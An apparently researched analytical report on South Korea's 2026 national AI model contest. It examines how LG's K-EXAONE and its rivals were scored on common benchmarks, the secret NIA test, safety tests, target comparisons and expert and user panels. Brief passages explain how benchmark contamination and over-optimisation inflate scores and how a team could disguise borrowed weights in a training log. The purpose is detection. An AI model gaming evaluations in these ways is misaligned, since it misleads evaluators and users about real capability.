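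In August, the ministry published the gap between first and last place in each part without naming the teams, which it could also have done in January. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reported that the ministry released every team's second-round scores a few days later, on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. That release did not include the first round, and the ministry does not appear to have published the missing January scores since. If it again waited for the teams' consent, it would need that of Naver Cloud and NC AI, which have both left the contest, and NC AI has little reason to agree.

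## The 13 common benchmarks and LG's average of 72

On 11 January, LG AI Research announced that K-EXAONE had averaged 72 on the 13 common benchmarks, the highest of the five teams, and had come first in ten of them. Four days later the ministry confirmed that LG had the top score for the common benchmarks, 14.4 points out of 20, but it did not publish an average or say how many tests LG had won.

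The two figures agree if the ministry took a plain average of the 13 scores and scaled it to 20 points:

0.72 × 20 = 14.4.

LG rounded its average to a whole number, so any official score from 14.3 to 14.5 would have matched it. The match is still close, which suggests that LG either quoted the official results or ran the same tests in much the same way. It is not evidence for the ten wins, because a team can average 72 with any number of first places, and LG is the only source for that claim.

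### What LG and the ministry disclosed

The ministry described the common benchmarks only by area: agents, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and instruction following. LG published a chart comparing all five teams. The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* and Digital Today both printed it as an image, but neither article names the 13 tests, gives the rivals' scores or identifies the three tests that LG did not win. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* repeats only the headline figures. The chart's contents do not appear to be available as text in Korean or English, so it remains unclear which teams beat LG and on which tests.

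It is also unclear who ran the tests. Digital Today reported that the ministry released the results with NIPA and the TTA, but that does not show who produced them. LG had figures for all five teams before the evaluation was over. Either the organisers had already shared them with the contestants, or LG had tested its rivals' models itself, which it could do because every team had published its weights. The match with the official 14.4 makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

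The published figures put limits on the rivals' scores on the common benchmarks. The other four teams averaged about 29.6 points out of 40 across all the benchmarks. None of them scored above 9.2 on the NIA benchmark or above 10 on the target benchmark, so they must have averaged at least 10.4 points on the common benchmarks. On the scale LG used, the rivals' average was therefore at least 52, and no rival was above 72.

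LG's claim of ten wins means that K-EXAONE beat or equalled the best of four rivals on ten tests. At least one rival did better on each of the other three, but not necessarily the same one each time. Against any particular rival, K-EXAONE may therefore have won or tied on 11, 12 or all 13.

### Tests that the teams' own reports share

Most of the teams published their own results when they released their models, and these results overlap on a few well-known tests in the areas the ministry named. Some of those tests may well have been among the 13, but the overlap doesn't prove it. The scores below come from the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*.

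| Test | Task | How it is marked | K-EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options | A program reads the chosen letter | 83.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 postgraduate-level science questions with four options | A program reads the chosen letter | 79.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by specialists in many fields | A language model compares the answer with the official one | 13.6 |
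| AIME 2025 | 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition | A program compares the final number | 92.8 |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length | A program checks every condition | 89.7 |
| IFBench | The same, with less familiar conditions | A program checks every condition | 67.3 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer-service cases for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company | A program checks whether the case ended correctly | 73.2 |

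For multiple-choice questions, LG told the model to think step by step and to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. Guessing would score about 10 on MMLU-Pro and 25 on GPQA-Diamond. It would score almost zero on Humanity's Last Exam, where most questions are not multiple-choice. LG used only its questions without images and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to mark each answer right or wrong.

IFEval and IFBench test how well a model follows instructions more than what it knows. A request might ask for an essay that uses a given keyword in the third sentence, and an excellent essay with the keyword in the fourth sentence would fail. If a request has several conditions, the answer has to meet all of them. LG used "strict" marking for IFEval but "loose" marking for IFBench, which allows some superficial formatting, such as an introductory line before the answer.

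In τ²-Bench, one language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight, and the model under test plays the company's agent. The agent has the company's rules and software tools for looking up and changing records, and it has to resolve the request over several messages. In the telecoms cases, the customer also has tools, such as phone settings, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

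On τ²-Bench, K-EXAONE scored 60.4 on the airline cases, 78.6 on the shop cases and 73.5 on the telecoms cases. The plain average of the three is 70.8. LG reports 73.2 because it weighted each score by the number of cases, and the airline set, K-EXAONE's weakest, has only 50 cases against 114 in each of the others. Both methods are defensible, but nobody has said which one the ministry used, or whether it used τ²-Bench at all.

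### One problem, from question to mark

The first problem of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which "17" divides "97". In base *b*, "17" means *b* + 7 and "97" means 9*b* + 7. A model could solve it like this:

1. Rewrite 9*b* + 7 as 9(*b* + 7) − 56. The first part is always divisible by *b* + 7, so *b* + 7 has to divide 56.
2. Since *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 is above 16. The only divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56.
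3. So *b* is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

LG's prompt gives the problem and tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. A program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with 70. If the two don't match exactly, a language model can check whether they are equivalent. Only the final answer is scored, as 1 or 0, so a model that guessed 70 would get 1. A model that found both bases but wrote "21 and 49" in the box would get 0.

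The test has only 30 problems, so one lucky or unlucky answer moves the score by 3.3 points, and testers usually repeat the whole test. *First-step Evaluation Report* follows the method of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, giving the model each problem ten times and averaging all 300 marks. LG must also have repeated the test, because its score of 92.8 is impossible in a single run, where 27 right answers give 90.0 and 28 give 93.3.

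If a model solves this problem in nine runs out of ten, the problem adds 3 points to the model's AIME score. If AIME was one of the 13 tests, that would add 0.23 to the average and less than 0.05 to the team's total out of 100. A single MMLU-Pro question would count about 1/400 as much as an AIME problem, because the tests have equal weight and MMLU-Pro has about 400 times as many questions.

### The rivals in their own reports

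The next table compares K-EXAONE's scores with those in *A.X K1 Technical Report*, *Solar Open Technical Report* and NC AI's model card for VAETKI. The scores are for the models' reasoning modes, though VAETKI has no separate mode to choose. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and AA-LCR consists of questions about long documents. The ministry did not mention coding or long documents among the areas the common benchmarks cover.

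| Test | LG, K-EXAONE | SK Telecom, A.X K1 | Upstage, Solar Open | NC AI, VAETKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 71.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 79.1 | 74.0 | 68.1 | 53.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| IFEval | 89.7 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| IFBench | 67.3 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 84.3 | |
| τ²-Bench, telecoms | 73.5 | 58.1 | 55.6 | |
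| LiveCodeBench | 80.7 | 75.8 | 74.2 | |
| AA-LCR | 53.5 | 36.0 | 35.0 | |

K-EXAONE leads in every row, which fits LG's first place but doesn't reflect its losses on three tests. Either the reports don't have those tests in common, or the rivals did better under the organisers' conditions than under their own.

On the five tests that all four teams reported, the unweighted averages are 66.7 for LG's K-EXAONE, 61.8 for A.X K1, 60.1 for Solar Open and 53.7 for NC AI's VAETKI. NC AI also came last in the contest. Scaled to 20 points, the averages range from 10.7 to 13.3. If the official results were similarly spread, the common benchmarks separated LG from NC AI by only two or three of the 100 points.

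However, the teams did not test under the same conditions. LG, Upstage and NC AI all included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in their comparisons, a model with several reasoning settings that control how long it works on a problem before answering. LG used the "high" setting, NC AI used "medium" and Upstage reported both. LG used official scores for foreign models where they existed and otherwise ran the tests itself.

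| gpt-oss-120b on | LG, high | Upstage, high | Upstage, medium | NC AI, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.7 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80.1 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| IFEval | 89.5 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 |
| IFBench | 69.5 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 75.0 | |

Even at the same setting, two teams' scores for this model differ by up to about four points. K-EXAONE leads A.X K1 by two or three points on MMLU-Pro, IFBench and AIME, which could easily come from differences in testing. Its leads of 11 points over Solar Open and 26 over VAETKI on GPQA-Diamond are too large to explain this way.

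The reasoning setting matters much more, with a higher setting adding nearly 17 points to gpt-oss-120b's AIME score. NC AI compared VAETKI with gpt-oss-120b at the medium setting, which made the two models look closer than they would have at the high setting. VAETKI still trailed by 20 points on GPQA-Diamond.

K-EXAONE depends on reasoning at least as heavily. When LG switched reasoning off, the model's AIME score fell from 92.8 to 44.6 and its IFBench score from 67.3 to 40.5. An official average of 72 would be hard to explain unless the organisers let the model reason at length. Allowing long reasoning probably put VAETKI at a disadvantage, because it can handle only 32K tokens, including the question and its reasoning, whereas LG allowed K-EXAONE 128K for most tests.

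Coding scores are the least comparable. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, and each team can choose which period to cover. SK Telecom used problems from February to May 2025, while Upstage used all problems up to the sixth version. Upstage tested Solar Open again when it released its next model, and *Solar Open2 250B* lists a LiveCodeBench score of 56.5 for Solar Open instead of 74.2. Solar Open's weights were the same, so the score probably fell because the set of problems was newer or harder. The other scores changed less, with GPQA-Diamond falling from 68.1 to 66.2 and IFBench rising from 53.7 to 57.7.

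### Naver's model and the simulated customer

Naver Cloud's model is missing from the tables above because its report shares hardly any international tests with the others. The exception is τ²-Bench, for which *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* reports scores of 58.0 in airline, 71.6 in retail and 65.1 in telecom. Each is a little below K-EXAONE's score and well above Solar Open's. These are strong results for a model with 32 billion parameters.

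Those scores came from tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the customer. When Naver replaced it with the newer GPT-5.1, its own model's telecoms score rose from 65.1 to 92.3, while its shop score fell from 71.6 to 67.2. The telecoms score may have risen because the customer has to carry out part of the repair in those cases, and a better customer can follow instructions more reliably. But GPT-5.1's score as the agent barely improved with the new customer (80.9 to 81.2), so this can't fully explain the increase.

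LG's report does not specify which model played K-EXAONE's customers. Naver's model would rank below K-EXAONE's 73.5 on telecoms with GPT-4.1 as the customer, and far above it with GPT-5.1. Among the shared international tests, this is the only one where a rival's published score beats LG's. A detail of the set-up can therefore change which model wins, and these scores do not establish that τ²-Bench was one of LG's three losses.

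Korean-language tests allow a fuller comparison. They were probably not among the common benchmarks, which the ministry chose from internationally known tests, but they help show whether the contestants were any better at Korean than at English.

| Test | K-EXAONE | A.X K1 | Solar Open | HyperCLOVA X Think | VAETKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro, professional knowledge | 67.3 | 68.1 | 64.0 | | 58.4 |
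| KoBALT, the Korean language | 61.8 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| CLIcK, language and culture | 83.9 | 84.9 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 75.5 |
| HRM8K, mathematics in Korean | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 | | 70.6 |

SK Telecom is narrowly ahead on two of the four. One is KMMLU-Pro, which uses questions from Korea's professional licensing exams. LG came second on this test despite knowing it well, since several members of its K-EXAONE team helped write the paper that introduced it, *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025).

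There is some reason to doubt LG's big lead on KoBALT. LG reports that its previous model, EXAONE 4.0, scored 25.4 on this test, but Naver tested the same model and got 48.3. That 23-point gap is larger than K-EXAONE's lead over any of its rivals. The likely causes are differences in the reasoning settings and in how each team's software finds the answer in the model's response. Naver's software, for instance, marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in it.

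### K-EXAONE against foreign models

LG compared K-EXAONE with three foreign open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3-235B is almost exactly the same size as K-EXAONE, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the three, is nearly three times as large. The last column below gives K-EXAONE's score as a percentage of DeepSeek's.

| Test | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Share of DeepSeek's score |
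|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 67.3 | 69.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 108% |
| AIME 2025 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 80.7 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 79.1 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 96% |
| τ²-Bench, telecoms | 73.5 | 60.3 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.4 | 62.4 | 25.0 | 73.1 | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 29.0 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 46.4 | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 14.9 | 18.2 | 25.1 | 54% |

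SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real faults in software projects, and Terminal-Bench asks it to complete tasks on a computer's command line.

LG's report gives scores for all four models on 17 international tests covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, tool use, instruction following and long documents (counting the three parts of τ²-Bench separately). K-EXAONE beats gpt-oss-120b on ten of them and Qwen3-235B on 11, but DeepSeek-V3.2 on only three. LG had aimed to exceed the performance of the world's best models, but K-EXAONE is roughly on a par with good open-weight models from the summer of 2025 and somewhat behind the best open-weight model available when the evaluation began.

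The ministry's target was 95%. K-EXAONE scores at least 95% as high as DeepSeek-V3.2 on nine of the 17 tests. Its average over all 17 is 64.3, or 92% of DeepSeek's 69.9. LG's model met the target comfortably in school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge, where all the good models score about the same, but missed it by a wide margin in software work and on the hardest questions.

Some of the gap in software scores may come from the test set-up. A model needs a supporting program, called a scaffold, to open files and run commands, and better scaffolds give better scores. LG deliberately used a simple scaffold to run K-EXAONE on SWE-bench, whereas official scores for foreign models may come from their developers' preferred scaffolds. For BrowseComp, a test of web research, LG gave K-EXAONE two helpers to summarise pages and condense the record of its search. It scored 31.4, compared with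 DeepSeek's official score of 51.4. LG declined to rerun the foreign models on BrowseComp because each developer's search system works differently.

### What a plain average hides

A plain average counts a point on every test equally, though points on different tests are rarely worth the same. Three more points on Humanity's Last Exam would mean K-EXAONE answered over a fifth more questions correctly. Three more points on AIME would eliminate about 40% of its remaining mistakes. A three-point gain on MMLU-Pro might result only from a change of prompt.

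Tests on which every model scores near the maximum also have little effect on the ranking. The four models in LG's comparison are within one point of each other on AIME, so including it would raise all their averages by almost the same amount. Tests with widely spread scores affect the ranking much more. Among the Korean teams, the gap between first and last is 26 points on GPQA-Diamond and 13 on MMLU-Pro, so GPQA-Diamond counts for twice as much in practice.

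Counting wins has the opposite fault of ignoring the size of the gaps. K-EXAONE beats Qwen3-235B by half a point on AIME and by 28 points on the telecoms cases of τ²-Bench, and each counts as one win. A team could win ten of the 13 tests by one point each, lose the other three by 20 points each, and finish almost four points behind on average. LG also had the highest average, and its official score of 14.4 is better evidence of its lead than its ten wins are.

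The average depends most of all on the choice of tests, and more than one set of 13 tests in LG's report averages about 72. K-EXAONE averages 72.1 on the nine tests in the first comparison of the Korean teams plus the four Korean-language tests. If the four Korean-language tests are replaced with two more mathematics tests (IMO-AnswerBench, 76.3, and HMMT, 86.8) and the other two parts of τ²-Bench, the average is 72.0. Both sets would give an official score of 14.4, so the official 13 can't be identified from the score.

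A different choice of tests would have given K-EXAONE a very different average. Its average on the second of those sets falls from 72 to 55 if the four tests on which it did best (AIME, IFEval, HMMT and MMLU-Pro) are replaced with four harder ones from the same report. The replacements are SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp, Terminal-Bench and the professional version of LiveCodeBench, on which K-EXAONE scored 25.9.

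On 31 July 2026, LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, a much larger successor to K-EXAONE, and published results on 24 benchmarks in nine categories. The original K-EXAONE averaged 63.3 on those tests, lower than its 72 in January because LG had chosen a harder set. Comparing the new model's average with 72 instead of 63.3 would understate its improvement by almost nine points.

### How later models do on the same tests

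K-EXAONE's scores were respectable in January 2026 but were soon outdated. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, a page about an Alibaba model from early 2026, also lists scores for the leading American models of the time. On MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 89.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 89.8. K-EXAONE's 83.8 was 93% of Gemini's score, just short of the ministry's target. It ranked higher on IFBench, where its 67.3 was below GPT-5.2's 75.4 and Gemini's 70.4 but well above Claude's 58.0.

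By the middle of 2026, the best open-weight models had moved well ahead on the harder tests. In NVIDIA's comparison of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with six others, scores ranged from 86 to 91 on GPQA-Diamond, from 74 to 82 on IFBench, and from 23 to 38 on Humanity's Last Exam, where K-EXAONE had scored 13.6. These ranges understate the present standard because the strongest closed models at the end of 2026 are newer still.

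Smaller models also caught up with K-EXAONE. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, with 35 billion parameters, scored 85.6 on MMLU-Pro, 83.4 on GPQA-Diamond, 19.6 on Humanity's Last Exam and 70.1 on SWE-bench Verified. All four scores are higher than K-EXAONE's, although Qwen 3.6 has about a seventh as many parameters and could run on a single chip, while K-EXAONE needs three of the same kind.

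The Korean teams improved at a similar pace. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 scored 86.3 on GPQA-Diamond, up from its predecessor's 66.2, and 28.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 11.5. Its reported gain on MMLU-Pro was smaller, from 80.4 to 86.2. These scores are higher than the January winner's on all three tests, by margins ranging from two points on MMLU-Pro to 15 on Humanity's Last Exam.

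## The NIA benchmark and the target benchmark

The remaining 20 benchmark points were split evenly between the NIA benchmark, which is the National Information Society Agency's own test, and the target benchmark. LG scored 19.2 of the 20 points and shared first place in both parts.

### A test with hidden questions

The NIA benchmark covered mathematics, knowledge and the understanding of long texts. According to Digital Today, it also covered reliability and safety, which the agency assessed with Korea's AI Safety Institute. The questions were probably secret. In August, Kim (2026) called the NIA's test a "confidential evaluation" in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, but the ministry did not say in its January announcement whether the questions were secret.

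Secrecy matters because models can memorise public tests. For example, the AIME problem about number bases is on the web with its solutions, so a team that collects trillions of tokens of web text may well collect them too. If it does, the model is trained to predict the answer, "70", after that problem. It can later produce that answer without solving the problem and get the same mark as a model that solved it.

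Even a team that removes known test questions from its training data can train on very similar problems or release whichever version of its model does best on the well-known tests. Both are harder to do with questions the team has never seen. In August, a South Korean government official said the ministry was also looking at whether teams had over-optimised their models for a particular test. If a model did much worse on the NIA's questions than on public ones, that would be a clear reason to suspect it.

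The protection is incomplete. The teams knew roughly which subjects the test would cover, and LG and NC AI had received Korean training data through the same agency. The agency could have downloaded the weights and kept its questions on its own machines, but it is unclear whether it did. If it used the companies' online services instead, the questions passed through the companies' servers.

Secrecy also has a price, because outsiders can't look for wrong answers in the marking key or check whether the questions were too easy.

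### The tie at 9.2

SK Telecom and LG both scored 9.2 out of 10. The tie is surprising because, in the companies' own reports, LG's K-EXAONE beat SK Telecom's A.X K1 on every international test the reports had in common.

The most likely explanation is that the NIA benchmark was fairly easy for both models. LG got 92% of the available points here but only 72% on the common benchmarks. When two models get nearly everything right, neither can pull far ahead. SK Telecom may also have gained from questions in Korean, since the two models were close on most of the Korean-language tests. Rounding could hide a small difference as well.

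A score of 9.2 doesn't necessarily mean that a model answered 92% of the questions correctly. Kim reported that in the August round, Upstage had a slightly higher raw total than SK Telecom on the NIA benchmark but received slightly fewer points. The agency therefore can't have simply scaled the total. It may have given some subjects more weight than others, and may have done the same in January.

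### How much safety counted

The ministry did not release any team's separate score on the safety part, the number of safety questions, or the kinds of harm those questions covered. The reports on the evaluation don't mention a required minimum safety score.

Safety can't have counted for much in the total, since the whole NIA benchmark was worth 10 points out of 100. If its five areas carried equal weight, safety was worth two points, and a model that failed every safety question would have lost fewer points than LG lost on the common benchmarks. LG and SK Telecom each lost only 0.8 points on the NIA benchmark, so on the same assumption each earned at least 60% of the safety points, which is a low minimum. Nothing comparable is known about the other three teams.

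### LG's own safety test

LG published more about safety than the ministry did, but it used its own test, which was not part of the contest. The test, KGC-Safety (Korean Global Civic Safety Benchmark), has 2,260 cases, ten for each of 226 risks. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* groups the risks into four categories. The scores below are the percentages of responses that counted as safe.

| Category | Risks | Example of a risk | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
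|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | Encouraging self-harm | 97.5 | 94.6 | 71.1 |
| Social safety | 75 | Helping someone commit a crime | 96.9 | 96.9 | 70.1 |
| Korean sensitivity | 60 | Distorting the history of a territorial dispute | 94.3 | 86.3 | 63.5 |
| Future risk | 36 | Getting round an AI system's safety mechanisms | 95.0 | 90.3 | 54.7 |
| All | 226 | | 96.1 | 92.5 | 66.2 |

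One question in the Korean category falsely assumes that people who fled North Korea are not really South Korean citizens, then asks how the law should classify and treat them. A model fails if it accepts this premise, because defectors are citizens with full constitutional rights. Other cases use several messages, languages other than Korean, or wording designed to trick the model.

Each risk has five criteria, and a response that breaks any one of them counts as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini grades the responses. The criteria for Korean topics draw on Korean law, including the National Security Act, so a foreign model can fail for an answer that is lawful in its own country. A useless model that refused every request would presumably score close to 100.

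LG wrote the list of risks, built KGC-Safety and trained the model, so a high score is to be expected, though LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0, scored only 58.0. WildJailbreak, a test of harmful prompts that LG did not write, is a better check. K-EXAONE scored 89.9 on it, up from EXAONE 4.0's 62.8, so the safety improvement was not limited to LG's own test. However, gpt-oss-120b scored 98.2 on WildJailbreak, although it scored below K-EXAONE on KGC-Safety.

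The results also depend on how people use the model. Switching off reasoning lowers K-EXAONE's KGC-Safety score from 96.1 to 88.4, roughly tripling the number of unsafe responses.

### Three figures for the same model

LG has published three different KGC-Safety scores for K-EXAONE. The technical report gives 96.1. Digital Today reported 97.83 from LG's January announcement, describing it as the average of the four categories. A day later, LG AI Research's English press release, *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026), gave 96.2. None of them explains the difference.

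No average of K-EXAONE's four category scores could reach 97.83, because all four are below it. Their plain average is 95.9, and weighting them by the number of questions gives 96.1.

The announcement's scores for the rival models, 92.48 for gpt-oss-120b and 66.15 for Qwen3-235B, match the technical report's totals after rounding. LG therefore seems to have changed only its own model's score, perhaps after retesting it or testing a slightly different version. Some variation between runs is normal because the model's output is partly random, but over 2,260 questions it would usually be less than one percentage point.

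A score of 97.83 means 49 unsafe responses and a score of 96.1 means about 88, so the 1.7-point gap represents about 80% more unsafe responses. The lower score is better to use because it comes with a breakdown and nearly matches the later press release.

LG AI Research reported that K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 across KGC-Safety and ROK-Fortress, a test that covers geopolitically sensitive subjects. This average doesn't show whether the new model did better or worse than the old one on KGC-Safety.

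### Who chose which target

The organisers used five tests in the target benchmark to compare each model with the leading foreign model its team had set as a target. LG and Upstage both got the full 10 points. Inven Global reported that the ministry referred to "the target models each company set" at the January briefing, so the companies had at least a large say in the choice.

Only LG's target is reasonably clear. Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Unveils "K-ExaOne"* reported on 30 December that LG had chosen Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as its primary target after looking for foreign open-weight models of similar size. The version in LG's technical report dates from July 2025, so it was barely recent enough for the ministry's six-month rule.

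LG said in December that K-EXAONE averaged 72.03 across 13 tests, and The Korea Times reported that it had reached 104% of the performance of its open-weight rivals. If both figures cover the same tests and the 104% is relative to Qwen3-235B, the target model averaged about 69.3. LG had its average two days before the official evaluation began, so its results on the common benchmarks probably came from its own runs, not the organisers'.

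In its statement on the first round, SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with a similar number of active parameters. Upstage's technical report used gpt-oss-120b for comparison. These could have been the two companies' official targets, but there is no confirmation.

### How unequal models can tie

The ministry has not published the formula for converting relative performance into points. The simplest rule would divide the model's average by the target's, cap the result at 100% and multiply by ten. The example below applies this rule to three invented models that take the same five tests.

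| Invented model | Its average | Its target's average | Relative performance | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 70 | 120% | 10 |
| B | 66 | 60 | 110% | 10 |
| C | 76 | 80 | 95% | 9.5 |

Models A and B get the same mark, although A is 18 points better. Model C is 10 points better than B but gets a lower mark because its team chose a stronger target.

Where the cap applies also matters. The next table illustrates this with K-EXAONE's and Qwen3-235B's real scores on five tests, taken from LG's report. The tests were picked for this illustration, and LG's official five are unknown.

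| Test | K-EXAONE | Qwen3-235B | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 84.4 | 99% |
| AIME 2025 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 101% |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.7 | 74.1 | 109% |
| IFBench | 67.3 | 52.6 | 128% |
| AA-LCR | 53.5 | 67.0 | 80% |

The five percentages average 103%, which would earn the full 10 points. If the organisers capped each test at 100% before averaging, K-EXAONE's large lead on IFBench could not offset its shortfall on AA-LCR, and it would get 9.6. Under that rule, LG's perfect score would mean K-EXAONE at least roughly matched its target on all five official tests.

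The choice of tests could matter even more. If GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics test HMMT replaced AIME, LiveCodeBench and IFBench, K-EXAONE would trail Qwen3-235B on all five tests and average 90% of its performance, which would earn it 9 points.

If Upstage's target was gpt-oss-120b, its perfect score would have depended on which reasoning setting was chosen for that model. On the six tests that appear in the comparison of reasoning settings above and for which Upstage published both models' scores, Solar Open's average is 102% of gpt-oss-120b's at the medium setting but only 89% at the high one.

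SK Telecom, Naver Cloud and NC AI all scored below 10. Their average must have been at least about 4.5, given the total benchmark points earned by the four teams behind LG. It was probably much higher, because that minimum assumes all four did as well as LG on the other two sets of tests.

### Was a relative score a good idea?

A relative score can reward a team for choosing a target it can easily beat. In LG's own results, K-EXAONE averaged only 92% of DeepSeek-V3.2's score, so it would probably have scored about 9 instead of 10 with that model as its target.

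Teams couldn't choose just any target. Digital Today described the comparison as state-of-the-art level, and the ministry's six-month rule excluded older models. The cap also limited the benefit of an easy target, since a team that doubled its target's score would get no more than one that matched it.

There is a good case for letting teams have different targets. SK Telecom's model had at least 16 times as many parameters as Naver Cloud's, so comparing both with the largest foreign model would mostly have rewarded size. The common benchmarks, which were worth twice as many points, already compared all five teams on the same tests. A separate target lets a small model earn credit for performing well for its size, which matters to customers who pay for the chips.

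But this only works if the targets were about equally hard to beat, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the targets were. The ministry was anxious to avoid publishing all the companies' scores, but naming the five targets and their tests would have revealed much less about them. The ministry dropped the target benchmark in the second round.

The ministry did not treat 10 out of 10 as proof that Korea had caught up. A journalist at the briefing asked how close the Korean models were to those of the big foreign companies. According to Inven Global, the ministry replied that some teams, including LG, had reached 100% or more of their targets' performance, but that there was "still a gap" with the very best models. In December, an LG representative was less cautious, telling Asia Business Daily that the company had achieved its goal of exceeding 100% of the performance of "the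 latest global AI models". LG's model did outperform Qwen3-235B on the tests LG chose, but it did not outperform DeepSeek-V3.2, which was already out.

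## The expert panel and the user panel

Ten outside experts and 49 users awarded the other 60 points. LG AI Research came first with both groups, getting 31.6 of the experts' 35 points and all 25 of the users'. The ministry described the markers and what they looked at, but it does not appear to have published a marking sheet for either panel.

### What the experts marked

The ten experts came from companies, universities and research institutes. According to Digital Today, they scored each team on its development strategy and technology, its results and plans, and its expected impact and contribution.

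The first-round weights of these three items are not public, but we can estimate them from later changes. Kim (2026), in *National AI Team Fails at ‘Point Allocation Design’*, reported that the ministry raised the impact item from 10 points to 15 for the second round. The expert total stayed at 35, so the other two items must have shared 25 points in January. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reported that the ministry said it had also given more weight to actual results in the second round. Results and plans were worth 10 points in that round, so they were probably worth no more than that in January. That leaves at least 15 points for strategy and technology, which was probably the largest item.

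Critics have said the experts were really marking business plans. *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot* (Park, 2026) made that argument about the August round, when strategy and technology carried only 10 points. The argument is weaker for January but still partly true, since about 10 points went to expected impact and some of the rest went to plans.

The ministry gave no reasons for LG's mark. Bizhankook wrote that LG scored well for specialised performance in fields such as biology, chemistry and manufacturing, but it is unclear whether this explanation came from the panel or the reporter.

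### What a training log shows

The experts read technical reports and training logs to see how each team had built its model. A technical report is the team's own account, written afterwards. The training software writes a training log as it runs, usually adding a line every few steps. Each line typically gives the time, the number of tokens processed so far, the speed and the "loss", which measures how bad the model's predictions are.

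The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A newly initialised model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its whole vocabulary. K-EXAONE's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so its loss should have started near

ln(150,000) ≈ 11.9.

A trained model might have a loss of around 2, which means it gives the right token a probability of about 14%. If a team had secretly started from another company's weights, its logged loss would start near 2 instead of 12. The team could disguise this by changing the vocabulary, because the weights tied to the vocabulary would then be new and the loss would start high. But the loss would fall much faster than in a run from scratch, since the rest of the model would already be trained.

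An expert can also check a log against the hardware. SK Telecom's A.X K1 took about 2.0 × 10^24 operations, and the company used up to 1,536 chips for 73 days, or about 9.7 billion chip-seconds. Each chip performed roughly 200 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of the H200's rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is plausible for a large cluster with the network problems SK Telecom described. If the log had shown the same run finishing in a week, the team's account would have been impossible, because the chips would have had to exceed their maximum speed.

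Genuine logs are also messy, because machines crash, the loss jumps, and engineers restart the run from a saved copy of the model. Months of this would be hard to invent consistently, but a log is a text file that somebody could edit. Loading a saved copy, measuring its loss and comparing it with the log is a stronger test. Records from the company that rented out the chips would also help, although in this contest SK Telecom and Naver Cloud held those records for their three rivals. It is not known whether the experts used either check.

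Even an accurate training log doesn't show who wrote the training text, so a team could train new weights largely on another model's answers without the log showing it. The log also may not reveal a pretrained part that the team took from elsewhere and never updated. Naver Cloud's technical report, not a log, disclosed the encoder weights that led to the company's elimination.

### What the users did

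The 49 users, who included the heads of AI start-ups, tried each team's website and scored its model on practical usefulness and cost-efficiency. The ministry has not said what tasks they tried, how long they spent on each site or how it divided the points between the two criteria.

### Was LG's 25 a raw mark?

LG's 25.0 out of 25 from the user panel was probably not a raw score, because that would require full marks from all 49 users. If each user gave one overall mark from 1 to 5, the highest possible total would be 49 × 5 = 245. If 48 users gave LG a 5 and one gave it a 4, the total would be 244, which converts to 24.9 points.

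Panels rarely agree like that. In August, the ministry did use a scale from 1 to 5, again with 49 expert users. Kim reported that the best team scored 189 out of 245, or 77%.

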